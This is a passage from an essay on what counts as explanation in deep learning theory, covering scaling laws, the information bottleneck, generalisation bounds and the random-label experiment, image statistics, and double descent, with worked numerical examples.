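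The corresponding test for singular learning theory is to vary the number of examples around the number the network really had. If the theory applies, the estimate of λ should settle to a steady value. The essay reports that it doesn't come close to doing so in the cases of interest.

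## When an accurate prediction is also an explanation

Engineers can forecast a large language model's loss before training it. They fit a formula to the losses of smaller models and extend the curve, without assuming infinite width or anything else about how networks learn. The forecasts are often accurate, but what they explain is less clear.

### Scaling laws and Kepler's laws

A scaling law is a formula, usually a power law, that relates a network's error to its size, data or computation. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.5 billion weights. When neither data nor computation held the models back, the test loss followed

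L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

where N is the number of weights and N₀ is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.949, so it cuts the loss by about 5%. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,100 times as large.

Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke, which scientists found as patterns in measurements and only later derived from deeper principles. Kepler's third law relates the length of a planet's year, T, to its distance from the Sun, a:

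T = a^(3/2)

Here T is in Earth years and a is in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 11.9 Earth years, and it does. But the formula doesn't explain why the exponent is 3/2 or predict how a heavier Sun would change the length of a year. Newton's theory does both. It implies that if the Sun had four times its mass, a planet at the same distance would have a year half as long. It also implies that if gravity weakened as 1/rⁿ, the exponent for circular orbits would be (n + 1)/2. The exponent of 3/2 therefore depends on gravity weakening as 1/r².

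Making a model larger lowers its loss, whereas changing a barometer's reading doesn't change the weather. A scaling law can therefore help to explain why one model has a lower loss than a smaller one of the same design. It doesn't explain why the relation is a power law or why the exponent is 0.076, and Simon and colleagues say that nobody yet knows.

Even the exponent depends on how researchers fit the curve. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss has a floor E that no model can go below, and a better formula is L = E + A/N^α. If someone leaves out the floor, the exponent they measure around a given size is roughly

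α × (L − E)/L

When the floor makes up three quarters of the loss, a true exponent of 0.34 looks like 0.085. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues included a floor and got an exponent of about 0.34 for model size. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that omitting the floor can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size. A theory that derives 0.076 exactly might therefore be explaining an artefact of the fit.

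### Deriving an exponent

Suppose that a task consists of many modes, like the patterns in the linear network. The k-th most important mode adds k^−(1+α) to the error until the network learns it. If a model of size N learns the first N modes, the error that remains is

(N+1)^−(1+α) + (N+2)^−(1+α) + … ≈ ∫ k^−(1+α) dk = N^(−α)/α

with the integral running from N to infinity. The sum is close to the formula even for small models. With α = 1:

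| Modes learned | Remaining error | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0952 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.0488 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 0.01 |

An exponent of 0.076 would require the importance of the k-th mode to fall as k^(−1.076). This is close to Zipf's law, where the k-th most common word in a large text appears about 1/k as often as the most common one.

Unlike the fitted curve, this derivation also predicts how the error would fall with other kinds of data and other ways of learning. If each mode were less important than the one before by a constant factor, the error would fall exponentially. If the model learned N modes at random, the expected error would fall linearly. If learning m modes took m² weights, the exponent would be α/2. The exponent therefore depends on both the data and how the network uses its weights, and the loss curve alone isn't enough to separate their effects.

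Another derivation starts from the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. Suppose D training examples are spread evenly over a region of dimension d. The gap between neighbouring examples is then proportional to D^(−1/d). A ReLU network joins the examples with flat pieces, which miss a smooth target by an amount proportional to the square of the gap. The squared error is therefore proportional to the fourth power of the gap, or

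D^(−4/d)

With d = 4, doubling the data halves the error, and with d = 40 it cuts the error by only about 7%.

In 2021 Yasaman Bahri and colleagues tested whether the exponent depends on the data. They trained networks to imitate other networks on inputs whose dimension they controlled, and the exponent fell roughly as predicted as the dimension rose. In experiments on photographs, they merged the categories into broader ones, which changed the task but not the images, and the exponent stayed about the same. Adding noise to the images changed it considerably. The experiments with controlled dimensions are better evidence for the formula, because the noise result shows that the inputs matter but doesn't confirm the number 4/d. For models with fixed features, Bahri and colleagues derived the exponent from how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues decline, which is another form of the calculation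 with modes.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes structure in the data as a leading hypothesis for what determines the exponent, but notes that the exponent can also depend on whether the network learns features and on how researchers preprocess the data.

### Rival derivations of the same law

Several other models also produce power laws, for different reasons. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model that predicts each word from the one before. The model represents words by fixed random lists of numbers, so its width limits how well it can tell them apart. Enoch and Dohmatob derive how its error depends on width, vocabulary size and the exponent in Zipf's law, and the predicted curves closely match experiments on two collections of text. Other theorists had derived scaling laws from the order in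 which models learn common and rare words. Enoch and Dohmatob derive one from limited capacity alone, and suggest that the uneven frequencies of words may cause both kinds of scaling law.

Barkeshli and colleagues show that loss can follow a power law without uneven frequencies in the data. They trained a small transformer to predict the next step of random walks on a graph with 8,192 points and about 53,000 randomly placed connections. Neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law. All the points are about equally common, and the influence of a walk's starting point decays exponentially. The transformer's loss nevertheless followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fitted much worse.

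Sampling error can produce a power law from such data. Estimating the probability of each step by counting steps in D examples gives an excess loss that falls as 1/D, whatever the probabilities are. That is an exponent of 1, so counting doesn't account for the transformer's exponent of 0.75.

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) locates the source of the scaling law in the network. A transformer uses the softmax function to turn scores into proportions, both in attention and when it predicts the next word. In small models, whenever one softmax layer had to concentrate almost all of its output on a few options, the loss fell with an exponent of 1/3, even without power laws in the data. In real language models, the scores in some attention heads grew with exponents close to 1/3, but the scores in the final prediction layer did not.

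*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) extends this idea by hypothesising that different data and architectures change the coefficients of scaling laws but not their exponents. If L = E + A/D^α, harder data would raise A but leave α unchanged. In physics, systems in the same universality class also share exponents near a critical point.

When several mechanisms can produce a power law, a good fit shows only that each of them might be responsible, much as Schelling's checkerboard model showed one way a city might become segregated. Finding power laws in both text and the loss therefore doesn't show that one explains the other.

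### Predicting the exponent from text

Simon and colleagues call it a decisive test of any theory of scaling laws whether it can predict the exponents from first principles. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, attempt this for the amount of training data. Their argument has four steps, in which P is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data:

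1. Tokens that are n places apart are correlated, and the correlation weakens as n^(−β).
2. A sample of P tokens has random noise of about P^(−1/2). The network can detect the correlation only where it exceeds the noise, so the furthest distance it can use grows as P^(1/2β).
3. Knowing the previous n tokens reduces uncertainty about the next one. The uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as n^(−γ).
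4. Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3 gives an excess loss that falls as P^(−γ/2β).

More data therefore helps mainly because it lets the network use words from further back. The researchers measured β and γ for a collection of short stories generated by language models and a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent | Cut in excess loss from doubling the data |
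|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 12% |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 9% |

For TinyStories, using a correlation over ten times the distance takes about 58 times as much text.

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions over most of the tested range. The theory also predicts that loss curves for different context lengths will coincide once rescaled using β and γ. The curves did coincide, and the match generally got worse when the researchers used values of β and γ outside the measured ranges. This is stronger evidence than a match with a single exponent because it tests the theory's account of when longer contexts become useful.

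Cagnetta and colleagues say that their formula has no free parameters, but it depends partly on neural networks. There are far too many possible contexts to measure γ by counting, so they had to estimate it from the losses of trained models before they could predict how networks would scale. The estimates are similar for several architectures, including some that aren't transformers, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The prediction isn't circular, because γ describes how loss changes with context, while the scaling law describes how loss changes with data.

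The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues support this by showing that losses at short distances fall faster than the overall loss. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, so the exponent depends on the type of network as well as the text. In an earlier study of artificial data, convolutional networks did better than this kind of argument allows. The experiments on real text used only a few tens of tokens of context, while the largest language models can take in more than 100,000.

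### Measurements that could separate the explanations

Competing explanations that agree on existing curves can still disagree about what would change the exponent.

| Proposed source of the power law | What should change the exponent |
|---|---|
| Modes of unequal importance | Making their importance fall faster or slower |
| Dimension of the data | Adding or removing independent variation in the inputs |
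| Usable context (Cagnetta and colleagues) | Changing how correlations or uncertainty depend on distance |
| Concentrated softmax layers | Stopping the layers from concentrating |

Someone could, for example, cut a text into blocks of 20 tokens and shuffle the blocks. This would preserve word frequencies and most neighbouring pairs but remove correlations over longer distances. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, the loss should stop falling in the usual way once the network can use about 20 tokens of context. A theory based only on word frequencies predicts little change. The softmax explanation predicts an exponent of about 1/3 both before and after shuffling, as long as the layers still have to concentrate.

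In a related experiment on language, Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on text generated by progressively simpler models, ending with one in which each word depends only on the previous word. As the text became simpler, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. This is evidence against a fixed exponent for model size and some evidence for a fixed exponent for data, although 0.5 is not 1/3.

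The comparison between TinyStories and WikiText can't settle the question. The two predicted exponents differ by 0.044, which is about 1.6 times the combined uncertainty, so a single exponent for both is still plausible. Reported data exponents for text also range from less than 0.1 to about 0.5 across studies. Researchers used different texts, training procedures and ways of handling the loss floor, and they would have to standardise these before they could learn much about mechanisms from the disagreement.

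Predicting the exponent is therefore a less decisive test than Simon and colleagues suggest, because a wrong mechanism can give the right number, especially when the margin of error is wide. A better test is to predict how the exponent will change when someone alters the text or the network, and then check the prediction.

### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck theory had trouble with this kind of test. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained tanh networks on a small artificial task with 12 binary inputs and measured, in bits, how much information each layer carried about the input X and the correct label Y. The layers first gained information about both. Then, over a much longer phase, they lost some of the information about X but kept the information about Y. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression. They attributed it to the randomness of ordinary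 training, in which each step uses a random part of the data, and argued that compression helps explain why networks generalise.

In *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, Räz (2022) uses the theory to argue that deep learning has a statistical kind of explanation. He starts from the philosopher Wesley Salmon's view that explaining an outcome means dividing cases into groups by the factors that change its probability. A group is homogeneous if no further factor would change that probability within it.

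Suppose that each photograph shows an animal with pointed or round ears, standing on grass or carpet, and that all four combinations are equally common. The animal is a cat in 90% of the pictures with pointed ears and 20% of those with round ears, whatever the background. Dividing the pictures by ears gives two homogeneous groups. Dividing those groups by background doesn't change the proportion of cats in them, so the background is irrelevant once the ears are known.

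Statisticians call ear shape a minimal sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that keeps everything relevant to the label and nothing else. Räz proves that Salmon's homogeneous divisions are equivalent to such summaries. In the example, the full description contains 2 bits and the summary contains 1, but both provide the same 0.40 bits of information about whether the animal is a cat.

The information bottleneck extends this idea to summaries that lose a little relevant information in exchange for being shorter. A summary T should make

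I(X; T) − b · I(T; Y)

as small as possible, where I is the information that one quantity provides about another and b sets the value of accuracy relative to brevity. If networks implicitly solve this problem, as the theory holds, then Salmon's account applies to them approximately. Räz describes the resulting explanation as general, mathematical and subcausal. It relies on which features are statistically relevant, without tracing how signals cause an output.

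### Networks that generalise without compressing

In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiments with other networks. Tanh networks compressed, but ReLU networks mostly did not, although they could generalise just as well. They also found networks that compressed without generalising well. When they removed the randomness from training by using all the data at every step, tanh networks still compressed.

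The reason lies partly in how researchers measure information. A network with fixed weights adds no noise, so an exact measurement would often show that a layer retains everything about its input. Researchers therefore sort each unit's outputs into bins and treat outputs in the same bin as identical. Take a single unit with the eight equally likely inputs ±0.25, ±0.75, ±1.25 and ±1.75, and bins of width 0.5:

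| Weight | Information with tanh | Information with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 2 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

As the weight grows, tanh first spreads the outputs over more bins and then pushes them all close to −1 or 1, so the measured information rises and then falls. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading out. At a weight of 10, the tanh unit's eight outputs are still different numbers, so no information has been lost, but they are too close together for the bins to separate.

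These results weaken the link between Räz's theorem and neural networks, but they don't refute the theorem, which concerns summaries in general. If a ReLU network generalises while retaining most of the information about its inputs, its success can't be due to finding a nearly minimal summary. Räz lists the paper by Saxe and colleagues among his references, but the problem remains for anyone who wants his account to explain why networks generalise.

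Networks may still learn to ignore what is statistically irrelevant, which is close to Salmon's idea, without going through the two phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described. When Saxe and colleagues gave networks inputs with separate relevant and irrelevant parts, the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant part, even when their total information about the input kept rising. This happened while the networks were fitting the data, with no separate compression phase.

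### Interventions on the quantities an explanation cites

In both cases, an explanation must correctly predict how the outcome changes when someone changes the quantities it cites, which a fitted curve may fail to do. For example, a curve fitted to models that companies have already released may predict the next model's loss from its size. But newer models also tend to be trained on more data and with better methods, so enlarging an old model might help much less than the curve implies. Kaplan and colleagues' curve is more reliable here because they varied size themselves.

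By this standard, the original information bottleneck explanation fails for the networks that Saxe and colleagues tested. It attributes compression to the randomness of training, but compression still occurred without it. It also attributes generalisation partly to compression, but changing tanh to ReLU removed most of the compression without harming generalisation.

Later work has defended parts of the theory. In 2019 Ivan Chelombiev and colleagues used bins that adapt to the range of each unit's outputs, and found that networks can compress even when their activation function doesn't level off as tanh does. The amount of compression varied greatly with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer correlated positively with generalisation. In the same year Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues added a little noise inside networks so that the information would be well defined. They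 concluded that the compression earlier researchers had measured was mainly clustering, in which inputs of the same class end up close together. This makes the measurements more meaningful, but the thing to be explained is now a geometric change rather than a loss of information.

Some experiments also change compression on purpose. Alexander Alemi and colleagues trained networks with an explicit penalty for retaining information about the input, and these networks generalised somewhat better on handwritten digits than networks trained with some other common methods of reducing overfitting. This supports the claim that compression can help, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks, which have no such penalty, generalise because they compress information about the input.

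In 2023 Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues proved an upper limit on the gap between training error and test error. The limit is lower when a network retains less information about its inputs beyond what the label requires. Because it is only an upper limit, a network that retains a lot can still generalise well, as the ReLU networks did. Simon and colleagues expect some account based on compression to turn out right, but they think theorists must first work out how training produces compression and which features of the architecture and data affect it.

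## Which kinds of generality make an explanation better

Only some kinds of generality make an explanation better. Newton's theory improves on Kepler's laws partly because it is more general, covering falling stones as well as planets. Deep learning theorists value generality, and some of their theorems hold for any network and any data.

### Bridges, cicadas and bicycles

The scope of an explanation is how many actual systems it covers. Its counterfactual range is how many possible changes to one system it handles correctly. An explanation may also apply across subject matters. Euler's theorem is general in all three ways. It covers every town with bridges, it gives the right answer for Königsberg whichever bridges people add or remove, and it also determines which figures someone can draw without lifting the pen or repeating a line.

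These kinds of generality don't always occur together. A list of a thousand towns where the walk is impossible has wide scope, but it doesn't show whether a new bridge would make the walk possible in any of them. A table could show whether the walk is possible for each of the 2⁷ = 128 combinations of Königsberg's seven bridges that might survive a bombing. It would have a wide counterfactual range but cover only one town.

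In *Mathematics And Explanatory Generality*, Baker (2017) argues that mathematics can explain because it picks out structural facts that go beyond any specific physical facts. One of his examples is the North American cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years. Since 13 is prime, a 13-year cicada meets a predator with a 4-year cycle only once in 52 years, while a 12-year cicada would meet that predator every time it emerged.

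His other example is a bicycle whose rear wheel always turns with the pedals. If the rider always skids to a stop with the pedals in the same position, the rear tyre wears in only a few places. With 14 teeth on the rear cog, a front cog with 47 teeth gives 14 places, one with 48 gives 7 and one with 49 gives 2. This is because 47 has no factor in common with 14, while 48 shares a factor of 2 and 49 shares a factor of 7.

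Nominalists, who deny that mathematical objects exist, can reply that an explanation gains nothing by applying to another subject, since biologists don't understand cicadas any better after learning about bicycles. A wider counterfactual range does improve an explanation, but only if it adds changes that bear on the question, and life cycles longer than the age of the universe don't. A long list of periods, without any number theory, could cover every relevant change. Mathematics would then improve the explanation only by making the same information easier to grasp.

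The reply is convincing about bicycles but less so about lists. The table of 128 combinations gives the same answers for Königsberg as Euler's theorem, but it doesn't show that the answers depend on how many land masses have an odd number of bridges. A nominalist could add a column for that number, but would need Euler's insight to know that it matters.

Scope matters when the fact to be explained is a pattern across systems, as with Lange's two pendulums. Generalisation in overparameterised networks is such a pattern, so an explanation of it needs some scope. But theorists can gain scope by leaving out factors that affect what is being explained.

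### Error bounds for any data

Statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed from around 1970, is the classical account of generalisation. It assumes that training and new examples come independently from the same source, but makes no assumptions about that source.

Suppose a learner chooses from a fixed collection of |H| rules after seeing m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the collection satisfies

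|training error − true error| ≤ √( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2m )

where the true error is the probability of a mistake on a new example. With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.023. A rule that gets 5% of the training examples wrong will therefore almost certainly get no more than about 7.3% of new examples wrong. Theorists call this uniform convergence, because it holds for all the rules at once and so for whichever one the learner picks.

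Most collections of interest are infinite. For these, theorists replace ln|H| with a measure of capacity, which is roughly how flexibly the collection can fit arbitrary labels. The gap between training error and true error then shrinks roughly as √(capacity/m).

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) illustrate the theory with someone who predicts from colour and softness whether a mango is good. If she considers only straight lines for separating good mangoes from bad, her class of rules is simple, and her success on mangoes she has tasted is a reliable guide to her success on new ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that this argument for simple classes doesn't depend on the world being simple. It shows that she will notice if no straight line separates mangoes well, but not that one does.

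The formula isn't useful for neural networks. A network with 1.65 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^(32 × 1,650,000) possible settings. With 50,000 training examples, the right-hand side is about 19, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

### The random-label experiment

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that the loose formula is only part of the problem. They trained a network of about this size on 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, first with the correct labels and then with labels chosen at random from the ten categories. They turned off the usual methods of preventing overfitting.

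| Labels | Training error | Error on new photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 14% | 14 points |
| Random | 0% | 90% | 90 points |

Guessing among ten categories is wrong 90% of the time, so the second network had memorised its examples and learned nothing else. Switching the usual methods back on reduced the first network's error on new photographs only from 14% to 11%, so those methods aren't the main reason it generalised. A larger network fitted random labels for 95% of the photographs in ImageNet, which contains more than a million.

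The two CIFAR-10 runs had the same architecture, training procedure, number of examples and training error, so a bound that depends only on these has the same value for both. The bound must also hold for the network trained on random labels, so it can't be lower than 90 points. That makes it useless for the other network, whose gap is 14. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the same training procedure reached functions that fit random labels, which counts against the idea that training reaches only a small and simple part of what the architecture can compute.

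The classical bound has very wide scope because it holds for any source of data, but its counterfactual range is poor for explaining generalisation. Replacing correct labels with random ones destroys generalisation but doesn't change the bound.

Unpredictable labels cause another difficulty. Suppose even the best possible rule gets 10% of new examples wrong. A network that fits every training example then has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however many examples it is trained on, so no correct bound on the gap can shrink to zero. Yet the network may be almost as accurate as the best rule. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this benign interpolation, meaning a perfect fit to the training data that barely reduces accuracy on new data.

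Some later bounds depend on properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter found that such bounds can grow as the training set grows, even though the network's actual error falls. They also proved that uniform convergence can fail even when the collection of functions includes only those that training would produce, all of which generalise well.

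A simplified version of their linear example shows how. Each of 100 training inputs has one useful coordinate, equal to 0.2 times the label (1 or −1), and a million coordinates of random noise, whose squares add up to about 32. The learner multiplies each input by its label and adds up the results to get its weights. The score is the classifier's output times the correct label, so it is positive when the answer is right.

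| Input | From the useful coordinate | From the noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | About 0 | About 4 |
| Training example | 4 | About 32 | About 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | About −32 | About −28 |

The classifier gets almost every new example right but every reversed example wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the 100 reversed examples were as likely to turn up as the original ones. So for almost any training set, the classifier that the learner would have produced from the reversed set generalises well but gets every example in the training set wrong. Uniform convergence has to cover this pair of classifier and training set, so its bound on the gap between training and test error is close to 1. The learner would never choose that classifier after seeing that training set. Covering such pairs makes the guarantee more general, but they are as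 irrelevant to the learner's success as billion-year cicadas are to real ones.

Nagarajan and Kolter's result applies to one method of proof, and other methods give better bounds. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained informative bounds for real networks in 2022 by showing that trained networks can be compressed. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, these bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data are compressible. Lotfi and colleagues support that assumption by pointing to the structure of real datasets.

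### What images contribute

The philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that any account of why networks generalise must include this structure. They focus on images, and much of their evidence comes from other researchers' studies.

In the 1990s Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. They measured how strongly brightness varies at each spatial frequency k, where a high frequency means fine detail, and found

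S(k) = A / k^1.81

Doubling the spatial frequency divides the strength by about 3.5, whether the starting point is broad shapes or fine texture. Averaging blocks of up to 32 × 32 pixels, which is like zooming out, left the distribution of contrast unchanged, a property called scale invariance. Even turning every pixel pure black or white changed the exponent relating strength to frequency only from 1.81 to 1.80.

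Ruderman reproduced the pattern with a model in which cardboard shapes of random sizes and shades of grey land on top of one another. Brightness is constant within each shape and jumps at its edges. In real photographs, too, brightness usually changes little between neighbouring pixels except where one object ends and another begins. Batterman and Woodward call this smoothness.

Correlations between pairs of pixels help show which pixels belong to the same object. Batterman and Woodward argue that telling cats from dogs requires higher-order correlations, which involve three or more pixels. In work with Stephan Wojtowytsch, they turned handwritten digits into black and white pixels and calculated how often two pixels a given distance apart were both white. Requiring a third pixel to be white too made digits such as 4 and 7 easier to tell apart.

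This shows that the information is there, but not that networks use it. Maria Refinetti and colleagues found better evidence that they do by making artificial versions of CIFAR-10. The simplest version matched the real images only in their averages and pairwise correlations, and others added higher-order correlations. The results suggest that networks learn the simpler statistics before the higher-order ones.

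Other evidence is weaker. Noam Levi and Yaron Oz found power laws in the pairwise correlations of several standard image collections. Batterman and Woodward take this as a sign of higher-order structure, but artificial data with only pairwise correlations follow the same law. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney found that the eigenvalues calculated from a network's weights develop a long tail during training. The weights may have acquired this pattern from the data, but many other processes also produce long tails.

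If the structure of images matters, networks should do worse on data that lack it. Batterman and Woodward point to tables, where a column of ages may sit next to a column of postcodes. Ordinary networks have often done worse on tables than methods based on decision trees. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues beat those methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows with a transformer they had first trained on artificial tables. This supports the broader claim that success depends on how well the network matches the data.

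A referee objected that any such fact about data can be redescribed as a restriction on the class of functions. If training favours functions with small weights, and such functions suit images, one could say that the network has a small effective class of functions. Batterman and Woodward accept that this is sometimes possible, but reply that generalisation still depends on the data. Training favours the same functions whether the labels are correct or random, but the network generalises only when they are correct. They add that some helpful features of data aren't restrictions on functions. For example, few photographs show something halfway between a cat and a dog.

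The answer counts against the referee, but also against part of their own explanation. In the random-label experiment, both networks were trained on the same photographs. Only the connection between photographs and labels changed, so the photographs' smoothness and scale invariance can't explain why only one network generalised. Higher-order correlations can, provided they differ between categories. Random labels remove those differences by putting the same mixture of photographs into every category.

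Batterman and Woodward also conjecture that smooth images suit networks because training favours smooth functions. These are different kinds of smoothness. An image's smoothness concerns how brightness changes from pixel to pixel, while a function's smoothness concerns how the network's answer changes when the whole image changes.

Rearranging the pixels of every photograph in the same way removes the similarity in brightness between neighbouring pixels but preserves all the correlations in new positions. A fully connected network, in which every unit in the first layer receives every pixel, generalises as well on average when trained on the rearranged photographs, because the distribution of its random starting weights is the same for any arrangement of pixels. A convolutional network usually does worse because it relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels. The similarity between neighbouring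 pixels therefore helps to explain the success of convolutional networks but not that of fully connected ones.

### Occam's razor without a theorem

Many researchers instead explain benign interpolation by a preference for simplicity. On their account, many functions fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent tends to find a simple one, such as a smooth function or one with small weights. Mikhail Belkin describes choosing the smoothest such function as "a very pure form of Occam's razor".

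Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this is a different kind of simplicity from the classical one. Classical theory guarantees that simple classes of functions generalise reliably, whatever the individual functions are like, so a handful of very complicated functions has the same guarantee as the same number of straight lines. The functions sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but the class has infinite capacity.

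The newer accounts apply simplicity to individual functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem showing that simple functions generalise. Whether a function counts as simple also depends on how one describes it. They conclude that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar methodological rule.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap. One could assume that the world is simple, but such a general assumption is hard to believe. People may also produce simple patterns by how they collect and organise data. Or researchers could look for assumptions that hold in particular domains, as Batterman and Woodward do for images. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this last option something of a retreat, because it gives up the generality of the classical theory. But it is an improvement for someone who wants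 to know why networks generalise on photographs. An account of what photographs and their labels are like covers fewer cases than the classical bound, but it can give correct answers about what happens when the labels change.

### Double descent in linear regression

Classical theory suggests that as a model gets larger, its error on new data first falls and then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a different curve, which they called double descent. The error peaks when the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, then falls again as the model grows further.

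Linear regression is simple enough that we can calculate the curve. Suppose there are n training examples and p independent, normally distributed features, each with variance 1. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance 1, and r² is the sum of the squares of the true weights. The learner minimises the squared error on the training data. If p is greater than n, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the learner takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent also finds this set if all the weights start at zero.

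Apart from unavoidable noise, the average error on new examples consists of bias, which would remain even if the training data had no noise, and variance, which comes from fitting that noise.

| | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| p < n − 1 | 0 | p / (n − p − 1) |
| p > n + 1 | r²(1 − n/p) | n / (p − n − 1) |

With 100 examples, the formulas give:

| Features | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.0 |
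| 90 | 0 | 10 |
| 110 | 0.09r² | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.90r² | 0.11 |

The variance peaks when the number of features p is close to the number of examples n because essentially only one set of weights fits the examples. Those weights may be very large, much as two nearly parallel lines can cross far away. With many more features than examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the learner can fit the noise using small ones.

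But the bias rises as the variance falls. If r² = 1, the total error with 1,000 features is about 1, which is no better than always guessing zero. With ten features it is 0.11. So this model explains the peak and the second fall, but not why a very large network can do better than the best small one.

Changing the structure of the data changes that result. Suppose ten features with standard deviation 1 carry the whole signal, again with r² = 1, and another 10,000 features with standard deviation 0.01 carry none. The learner still fits its 100 noisy examples perfectly. It fits the signal mainly with the strong features, because that takes smaller weights, and it fits most of the remaining noise with the weak ones. On new examples the weak features add an error of only about 0.01 and the total error is about 0.12, so the interpolation is benign.

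Now suppose someone records the weak features in units 100 times smaller, so that all 10,010 features have variance 1. Only the units have changed, and the learner is still biased toward small weights, but its error rises to about 1. Whether small weights are a good choice therefore depends on the units. This supports Sterkenburg and colleagues' point that simplicity depends on the description, and Batterman and Woodward's point that a bias helps only if it suits the data.

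### Whether one curve means one explanation

Belkin and colleagues also found double descent in collections of decision trees. They first enlarged a single tree until it fitted the training data, then averaged more and more trees, and plotted both changes along one horizontal axis. Averaging reduces error for a separate reason, so the curve for trees has the same shape as the regression curve but not entirely the same explanation. Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that with a better measure of capacity, the curves for trees and several other methods return to the classical U shape. They did not examine deep networks.

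We can test whether the regression explanation applies to deep networks by checking whether the peak in test error responds to the same changes. The regression formulas imply that noisier labels should raise the peak and more training examples should move it towards larger models. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found both effects in deep image networks. Later work by Nakkiran and others indicates that a well-chosen penalty on large weights can remove the peak in both regression and networks.

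This is good evidence that the peak has a similar explanation in both cases, namely that a model with barely enough capacity can fit noise only by distorting the function it learns. But in regression the peak comes where the number of features equals the number of examples, while in a deep network it comes where training can only just fit the data, which depends on the labels and the training procedure as well as the number of weights. The regression formulas also don't explain a large network's accuracy after the peak, which depends on the structure of its data.

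Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, would question whether the double descent curve needs its own explanation. They note that double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models, and that suitable regularisation removes it. They therefore see little value in narrow hypotheses made to fit one puzzle, and think researchers should use such puzzles to improve broad theories, such as the theory of how error depends on a model's size.

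They parody the kind of explanation they oppose by rounding a network's weights to whole numbers and counting the primes among them. The count closely tracks test performance in examples of both double descent and grokking. They describe this finding as true but useless.

The regression account does well by their standard. It corrects the general belief that error must keep rising once a model starts to overfit, and it correctly predicts how the peak changes in deep networks. But the parody, the prime-number theory, shows that breadth doesn't separate good explanations from bad ones. It covers two phenomena and the regression account covers only one, so it would be the better explanation if breadth were the test. It fails because there is no reason to think that changing the number of prime weights would change the test error in the way the theory implies.

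Jeffares and van der Schaar judge explanations mainly by practical usefulness, and they accept that two equally accurate explanations can differ in usefulness. A narrow explanation can therefore be good. Nanda and colleagues explained only how one small network does one artificial task, clock arithmetic, but when they removed the five frequencies in their explanation, the network could no longer add.
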